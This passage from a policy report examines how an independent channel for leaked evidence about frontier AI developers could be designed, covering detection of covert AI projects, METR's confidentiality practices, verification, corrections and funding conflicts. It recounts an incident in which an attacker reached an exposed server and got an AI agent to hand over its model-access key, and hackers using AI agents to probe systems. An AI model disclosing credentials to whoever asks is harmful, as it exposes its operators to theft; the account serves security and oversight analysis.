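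The department cited Anthropic's alleged question to Palantir as one reason for declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and excluding Claude from its systems. In August the California court set aside that designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Other developers may still conclude that they shouldn't ask how the military uses their models, which would leave even fewer people outside the government who know how the models are used.

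### Would a consortium mostly expose American companies?

A consortium would receive most of its leaks from countries where leaking is least dangerous. Its stories would probably be mainly about American companies, even if Chinese ones behaved just as badly or worse.

Leaks from China do happen. In November 2019 the ICIJ and 17 partners published the China Cables, a set of Chinese government documents about the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. One was a secret manual for running the detention camps, with instructions to prevent escapes and hold people for at least a year. Another recorded that in one week of June 2017 a police data system had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps.

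The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications, but independent experts who examined them for the ICIJ thought they were genuine. Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur woman living in the Netherlands, later said publicly that she had helped to pass them on and had received death threats. She hoped that publicity would protect her.

The China Cables show that secret documents can get out of one of the most heavily policed places in the world. But they took about two years to reach the public, which would be too slow for much of the evidence about AI. Exiles from Xinjiang also had relatives in the camps, which gave them a strong reason to take risks. Employees of Chinese AI companies have many former colleagues and classmates abroad, but people are unlikely to take the same risks over a skipped safety test.

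The difference in risk affects how much readers can learn from a lack of leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each serious problem hidden at an American developer has a 20% chance of leaking within a year, while one hidden at a Chinese developer has a 2% chance. The table shows how likely a year without any leaks would be.

| | If there are 2 hidden problems | If there are 10 hidden problems |
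|---|---|---|
| American developers | 64% | 11% |
| Chinese developers | 96% | 82% |

A quiet year in the United States would be about six times as likely if American developers had 2 hidden problems as if they had 10, so it would be fairly good evidence that they had few. In China the ratio would be only 1.2, so a quiet year there would be almost no evidence of how many problems Chinese developers had.

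Readers could easily forget this if they saw ten stories about American companies and none about Chinese ones. American officials might also accuse the consortium of helping China. The bias is a good reason not to rank countries by the number of leaks, but it isn't a good reason to ignore the American evidence, which can be true even if other companies keep their secrets.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap by testing downloadable Chinese models, as METR has done. These tests show what a model can do but reveal much less about how the company trained it or what went wrong before release.

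### What can governments see that a consortium can't?

Scher considers a harder version of the same problem, in which governments have agreed to halt AI research and must catch anyone continuing it in secret. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. He lists 28 detection methods and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert projects. He ranked the methods by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks, not by testing them.

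The main reason is that AI research can leave very little physical trace. Scher cites an earlier estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or around 10²¹ operations. At the H100 speed and rental price used earlier, that much computing costs about $560. Nobody could find an experiment that small by watching data centres.

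The people working on a secret project are harder to hide. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, and any of them who joined such a project could report it. But he expects AI systems to do much more of the research, perhaps all of it, within several years, which would leave fewer people who could report a project.

Scher recommends secure and anonymous channels, which a consortium could provide. He also suggests large rewards, like the 10–30% of penalties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays its whistleblowers, and asylum for a whistleblower's family, but a consortium could offer neither. Asylum may matter far more than a secure channel to an engineer in Hangzhou whose parents live nearby.

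Governments can also do things that would be illegal or impossible for journalists, such as intercepting messages, following payments for rented chips, searching offices with a warrant and running sting operations. But they may not use these powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and Scher notes that none has ever done so.

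Government testing institutes, like Britain's AI Security Institute, can employ people with security clearances to check a model's answers against classified information. In the United States, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons worked with Anthropic to build a filter that detects dangerous questions about them. A private evaluator would struggle to do this because the list of dangerous questions is sensitive. Intelligence agencies could also tell an institute that a foreign state had stolen a model's weights, a theft the developer might not know about.

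But these institutes work for governments that buy and use the models. An American institute that found out what Claude had done in Caracas would belong to the government that ordered the raid, and it would have no obvious right to tell the public. Congressional committees and the Defense Department's inspector general are more independent, and they can ask for the department's records without anyone having to leak them. They are probably the only ones outside the chain of command who could establish what Claude did, though they might have to keep it secret too.

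## How would a channel for AI evidence have to be built?

Consider another engineer like the one in the section on the law. She believes that staff began using a new model before her company finished the safety tests its published policy requires, though the company says it finished them in time. By her account, several hundred staff got the model on 3 March, and the last required test finished on 14 March. She contacts an independent channel that collects evidence like hers. (The company, the engineer and the channel are all invented.)

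This claim is easy to check by the standards of the field, because two dates would settle most of it. The channel still has to take it through intake, legal advice, storage, technical review, the search for a second source, the company's reply, the decision to publish and possibly a correction.

### First contact and a lawyer

The intake editor should ask what a source knows before accepting any files. ICIJ's annual report lists an email address for tips and a number for Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp. These make it easy to get in touch, but a nervous source could send her most dangerous document in the first message, perhaps from a work laptop. The channel's website could offer only a short text box for first contact, with a warning not to attach anything.

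The company might also send somebody posing as a source to find out what the channel already has. METR warns its staff that confirming they *don't* have access to something can give information away. If an editor tells callers that the channel has nothing on one developer but won't answer about another, they can guess that it has something on the second. The editor should decline to answer all such questions, using the same wording each time.

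The engineer should talk to a lawyer who works only for her before she hands anything over. The AI Whistleblower Initiative already finds free lawyers for insiders, and the channel could pay for one. But it shouldn't decide what the lawyer advises, because the people running the channel want the document and she may be safer not copying it. If the lawyer tells her to go only to California's attorney general, the channel should accept losing the story.

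The lawyer will want to read the company's internal rules on raising concerns. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). At other companies, the engineer might have to open the policy on the company's own network, leaving a log entry that would look suspicious if a leak followed a week later. Some companies may have published more since then. The channel could collect these policies in advance.

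Suppose she decides to go ahead. She hands over one document, a schedule showing when each test finished, and describes the rest from memory.

### Where to keep the document

METR is the best precedent for storage because it already holds secrets from several rival developers. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted to the people on one project. The names of documents and chat channels start with the level, so staff don't have to remember it.

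When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Even when two people both know who the developer is, they are supposed to call it "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can use it or read its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's software that their colleagues can't open.

New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also logs slips and near misses and reviews them. Its list of easy mistakes includes displaying revealing meeting names on the screen outside a conference room, poor soundproofing, and forecasting on public prediction markets on topics where the forecaster has inside knowledge.

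Codenames may not hide a company's identity when there are only a few frontier developers. Anyone who overhears that a codenamed lab is releasing a model on Thursday will know which company it is once the model comes out.

For the engineer's claim, a channel could adapt METR's levels like this:

| Material | Who can open it |
|---|---|
| The engineer's name | The intake editor and her lawyer |
| The full test schedule | Two technical reviewers, on a computer that never goes online |
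| The two dates and the model's version number | Editors and reporters working on this story |
| The finished claim | All partners, then the public |

Each reporter would see only the files needed for their story. A reporter can write about a late test, for example, without seeing how the company trained its model. This is much stricter than the Panama Papers, where hundreds of vetted reporters could search the same files. The drawback is that fewer people could notice a mistake.

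#### The two attacks on METR

METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had nearly lost something important. The most sensitive of its four categories of company data includes release dates, training processes and internal incidents. The engineer's schedule would belong in that category.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in the login page's code, which an AI had largely written, caused the page to silently stop requiring a login. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key it used to reach AI models, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access, which the developer had been giving METR for free.

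METR took so long to notice partly because its own experiments use a lot of model access and produce many spurious errors. It also had no bill to check and could not set a spending limit on the key.

The researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the key gave access only to public models. Separating projects therefore protected sensitive material even though METR's other defences had failed. METR had published a long description of its security measures in February, including approved devices and strict logins, but most of them did not cover a personal server. A consortium of newsrooms would have hundreds of personal devices to protect.

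Separation worked less well in May. Hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, were using AI agents to help probe METR's public systems and were trying to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database wasn't supposed to hold anything sensitive, but someone had put some sensitive model data in it by mistake. METR took the service down during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty.

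The hackers had tried that service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything private. METR had been careful, but it was also lucky. Confidentiality levels only help if people file things under the right one, and the designers of a channel should assume that people will sometimes choose the wrong one.

METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems. After the March theft, it could also warn the company concerned, which a leak channel would find very hard to do. If thieves stole the engineer's schedule, a warning would tell her employer that the channel had it, and the employer would start looking for her. Without a warning, the company couldn't protect itself. The channel should ask each source at the start what it may disclose after a break-in, and should probably warn the company anyway if thieves have taken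 something dangerous.

#### One store or several?

A central store lets reviewers compare companies, but it is also a much better target. Suppose the channel holds evidence about five developers, and any store it builds has a 5% chance per year of a serious break-in. (These numbers are invented.)

| | One central store | Five separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one break-in per year | 5% | 23% |
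| Companies exposed by one break-in | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of losing all five companies' evidence in a year | 5% | About 1 in 3 million |

On average, thieves would get as much from five stores as from one, because a break-in is more likely but each store holds less. Separate stores mainly protect against losing everything at once. The last figure is too optimistic, since it assumes the break-ins are independent. If one administrator can open all five stores, a thief needs only that administrator's password. But splitting up the evidence should also attract fewer thieves, because each store is worth less to them.

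Keeping each developer's evidence separate and sharing only findings would work well for the engineer's claim. A reviewer for each developer could fill in the same short form, recording when staff first used the model, when the last required test finished, and how many people had access in between. The channel could then compare the five forms without pooling the developers' secrets.

A form works badly for questions that nobody thought to put on it. A reporter in Pakistan, for example, spotted an Indian actress in the Panama Papers without looking for her. The channel could let one or two trusted people read the evidence on several companies, in separate rooms and without taking notes out. But these people would be valuable to a thief or a recruiter, so the channel would have to watch them more closely than anyone else.

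The channel should also delete what it doesn't need. The schedule may list dozens of tests unrelated to the claim, and deleting those pages keeps them from being stolen later. But the channel may need the original to answer a complaint, and destroying it once a lawsuit looks likely could be illegal. A lawyer should therefore set the deletion date when the document arrives.

### Checking the document without exposing the engineer

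Two reviewers should read the schedule separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them. They wouldn't know what the engineer had alleged. An editor would ask them only which tests the schedule covers, when each test finished and which model version each was for. Citizen Lab did a similar blind review for the Pegasus Project.

Companies produce many versions of a model during training, so this claim could easily be about the wrong one. If the schedule is for version 12 but staff were using version 11, which passed its tests in February, the engineer is honestly mistaken. The test that finished on 14 March might also be one that the policy recommends but doesn't require. Reviewers who already knew the accusation would be more likely to miss either possibility.

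The channel then needs a second source that doesn't depend on the engineer, but looking for one could alert the company. If reporters call 10 employees and each has an independent 5% chance of telling a manager, there is about a 40% chance that the company hears about the inquiry. Checking the Panama Papers was easier because the ICIJ could compare the new files with a million older ones without calling anyone.

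Reporters should therefore begin with sources they can look up. An employee may have praised the new model on social media on 6 March, or the company's safety report may give the dates of its tests. An escrow service might also have a matching report. If none of these sources helps, the channel should publish only if the company confirms the dates. Under this rule, some true claims would never be published, especially those that few people know about.

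### Reply, publication and correction

The channel could put the claim to the company by asking when staff outside the testing team first used the model and when the last required test finished. A truthful company could answer in an afternoon, and the questions wouldn't reveal that the channel has a schedule. METR gave the companies in its spring pilot a week to comment on a draft, and a week seems about right here too. The company might use that time to announce a "minor delay" itself, which would annoy the reporters, but the public would still learn the main fact.

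A dispute between journalists in December 2024 is a useful precedent for these last stages. Four news outlets accused OCCRP, the reporting network that took part in the Pegasus Project, of hiding how much it depended on the US government. OCCRP answered their questions before publication and threatened to sue, according to Philippin and Candea's *The hidden links between a giant of investigative journalism*. Mediapart, the French outlet that published the story, reported that OCCRP's publisher, Drew Sullivan, wrote about one of the reporters that "you can never be sure who is a Russian asset". An AI company could attack the channel's reviewers similarly, particularly if they had worked for a competitor.

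OCCRP had a better complaint about evidence that the article left out. In a letter to Mediapart, OCCRP (2024) pointed out that a US official had sent one of the reporters the contract clause giving OCCRP "sole control over the editorial processes". The article didn't quote the clause, although the reporter had received it about 15 months before publication. A channel should publish the best evidence a company supplies, even if it doesn't change the conclusion. It should tell readers, for example, if the late test merely repeated one the model had passed in February.

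The German broadcaster NDR started the investigation of OCCRP but decided at the last minute not to run its own report. The other four outlets went ahead. A sensible rule for an AI channel would be that any partner can drop out but none can stop the others from publishing. The company will mention any partner that left, so the partners should agree beforehand on how to explain a departure. They should also agree on one sentence for the main claim, such as "staff used the model for 11 days before the company finished the tests its policy required". Calling the model "unsafe" would go beyond the evidence.

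Someone outside the reporting team should check what the channel has decided to withhold. METR (2026) used a good method to review five redactions in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. It looked at how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing passages mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The channel's reporters also have their own reasons to leave things out, so the outside reviewer should check their cuts in the same way.

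If a story turns out to be wrong, the channel should publish a corrected version and keep the old one available. METR did something similar with two versions of its review of the Opus 4.6 report, both with an appendix on the differences between them. Complaints should go to somebody who didn't work on the story and has a deadline for answering. OCCRP's letter asked Mediapart for seven corrections, and at least one would have taken only minutes to check. Mediapart's article said the amounts of American funding weren't on OCCRP's website, but OCCRP said they were in the annual report posted there.

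Corrections are harder for a consortium than for one newspaper. If 20 partners run the story and only three run the correction, most readers will never see it, so before partners get any material, they should promise to publish corrections. A full explanation of the error might also expose the engineer, because if partners wrote "We misread a schedule from the evaluation team", the company would know where to look.

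### Shares, job offers and free models

Few people can interpret a test schedule from a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one and still own shares. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. A channel should exclude people with shares in *any* frontier developer, because someone with OpenAI shares could gain from a damaging story about Anthropic. This would rule out some good candidates, such as Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity but kept his equity in OpenAI.

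Reviewers who hope to work for a developer have much the same conflict, and it is harder to detect. The channel could require them to report any conversation with a developer about a job immediately, and take them off stories about that company. It could also pay them for a year after they leave if they agree not to join a developer. That would be expensive and might still not match what developers pay.

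Free access to models, which METR accepts, is a less obvious problem. The $600,000 theft in March suggests how much such access can be worth, as that sum is about 7% of the ICIJ's 2025 revenue. A company could hurt an evaluator by withdrawing free access, without ever asking for a favourable report. The channel should pay for public models like any other customer, and it could then check its bills for signs of theft. It could accept free access to unreleased models, which it can't buy, and publish an estimate of what that access was worth.

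Apollo takes the opposite view on payment. It generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price that never depends on the result, and it won't accept grants or investments from them. Auditors in other industries work this way, and it is more honest than pretending that free access has no value. But a channel that publishes leaks could hardly charge the companies it exposes.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. METR cannot accept money from employees of frontier AI companies, or money that they direct. That rule doesn't cover investors, who include many of the obvious donors. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient's main funders include Dustin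 Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic.

A channel that refused all money from AI investors might struggle to get started, because the people most worried about AI were often early to invest in it. It would be more realistic to limit each donor to a small share of the budget and publish the amounts, as Epoch does for every donation of $70,000 or more. Donors should also disclose any stake in a developer.

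#### What OCCRP's funding did and didn't affect

Philippin and Candea calculated that the US government provided 52% of OCCRP's budget from 2014 to 2023. Sullivan put the share at 46%, leaving out money that OCCRP passed on to other organisations. By either figure, OCCRP relied heavily on one government.

The article also claimed that the US government could veto senior staff. OCCRP replied that only two of its 50 active grants had a "key personnel" clause. If OCCRP replaced the person responsible for meeting the grant's goals, the donor had to agree that the new person was equally qualified. But Sullivan had said on camera, "They can veto somebody", adding that OCCRP could then refuse the money. By both accounts, no donor had ever used this power.

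The accusation that OCCRP hid its funding seems too strong, since the amounts were in its annual reports. But it could have been more open with its partners. The New York Times told the reporters that OCCRP had not disclosed the nature of its funding to the newspaper.

Philippin and Candea raise a serious point about OCCRP's choice of subjects. Some American grants were only for work on particular countries, such as Russia and Venezuela, and OCCRP couldn't use American money to investigate the United States. OCCRP answers that it had plenty of other money for American stories and published several. Philippin and Candea did not question the quality of OCCRP's stories or find one that an official had changed, but a grant can influence what an organisation covers even if nobody alters its articles. A channel that took $5 million to investigate Chinese AI companies and nothing to investigate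 American ones would probably produce mostly stories about China. A channel for AI evidence should therefore refuse grants tied to a particular country or company.

American funding affected OCCRP most when it ended. The Trump administration dismantled the US aid agency, USAID, in early 2025, and OCCRP lost all of that funding and had to lay off dozens of people. It says it has kept publishing as often as before. The ICIJ was safer, partly because 22% of its 2025 revenue came from large individual gifts and another 4% from small donors. Without government money, it would still have taken in about $7.0 million, more than it spent, although some of that income was restricted.

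The dispute also hurt people who had nothing to do with the funding. IrpiMedia, an Italian newsroom in OCCRP's network, reports that the Maltese Labour Party's television channel used the dispute to discredit a Times of Malta journalist. Mediapart condemned this use of its article. Donald's *Journalism in Crisis* says the investigation helped Donald Trump and Elon Musk attack USAID. That seems doubtful as an explanation for the cuts, because they went far beyond journalism.

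Sullivan later predicted that news organisations would start taking down their donor pages, according to Drop Site News, another of the outlets behind the story. An AI channel would be foolish to conceal its donors, because it would be asking companies to be open about themselves, and they could embarrass it badly by finding a hidden donor.

### Three ways to organise the channel

The channel could be a consortium of journalists with its own technical laboratory, an evaluator that also accepts leaks, or a public office set up by law. Each would handle the engineer's claim differently.

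| Form | How it would find out the two dates | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists with a laboratory | From the engineer, public records and the company's reply | Anything its editors and lawyers think they can defend |
| Evaluator with a leak channel | From the company's own records, if it still had access | What its agreement with the company allows |
| Public office | By ordering the company to hand over the records | What the law permits or requires |

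#### Journalists with a laboratory

This form has the best precedent, since the Pegasus Project combined newsrooms with Amnesty's Security Lab. It also needs nobody's permission. Its main weakness is that it can't force a company to disclose anything. If the engineer's schedule is ambiguous and the company refuses to comment, the investigation may end there.

The laboratory might also have little to do. If each of five developers had a 10% chance per year of a substantial leak, as in the invented figures from an earlier section, 59% of years would have no such leak. Skilled engineers won't wait around for one, so they could spend most of their time testing public models and checking companies' published statements. That work would be useful anyway and would give the laboratory a reputation before the first big leak arrives.

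#### An evaluator that accepts leaks

An evaluator like METR would understand the schedule immediately and might be able to compare it with the company's own logs. But companies may refuse access to an evaluator that also takes documents from their staff. That would be reasonable, because they couldn't tell whether a published fact came from a leak or from something they had shown the evaluator in confidence. Apollo, for example, could hardly run an anonymous leak channel for OpenAI's staff while its terms limit which of those staff it can talk to without telling OpenAI.

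Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of getting access to a company and would learn 10 important facts from it in a year, or 9 on average. Suppose also that a leak channel would add one fact, with or without access, but reduce the chance of access to 50%. The evaluator would then learn only 6 facts on average. The channel would increase the average only if the chance of access stayed above 80%.

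The answer changes if leaked facts matter more than the facts a company volunteers. A company will readily show an evaluator many things it would have published anyway, but an insider may reveal a fact the company was hiding. If that fact were worth five of the others, the leak channel would be worth having even at a 50% chance of access.

Keeping the two organisations apart would be simpler. The evaluator could publish a list of the records it had seen, without their contents. If the list had no test schedule for March, the engineer would notice and could tell a separate channel. The company would have no reason to blame the evaluator, which wouldn't know who she was.

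#### A public office

A law could give an office the power to demand records, which would settle the engineer's claim in a day or two. It could also protect her from dismissal and entitle her to a reward, as Beri and Baker recommend. The other two forms cannot do this.

But the office would belong to a government that buys frontier models and may retaliate against a developer that criticises it, as the California court found in Anthropic's case. That government could use the office to search the records of a company it disliked and ignore complaints about one it favoured. The office might also find that the test was late and keep that finding confidential, as California's attorney general can with reports under SB 53.

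Legislators could reduce these risks by giving the head of the office a fixed term and requiring the office to publish a finding whenever a company's public safety statement turns out to be false. They would also have to protect the office's budget, as the end of USAID's grants to OCCRP shows. Even a well-designed office would have little power over developers abroad, and an engineer in another country might reasonably hesitate to give her employer's secrets to a foreign government.
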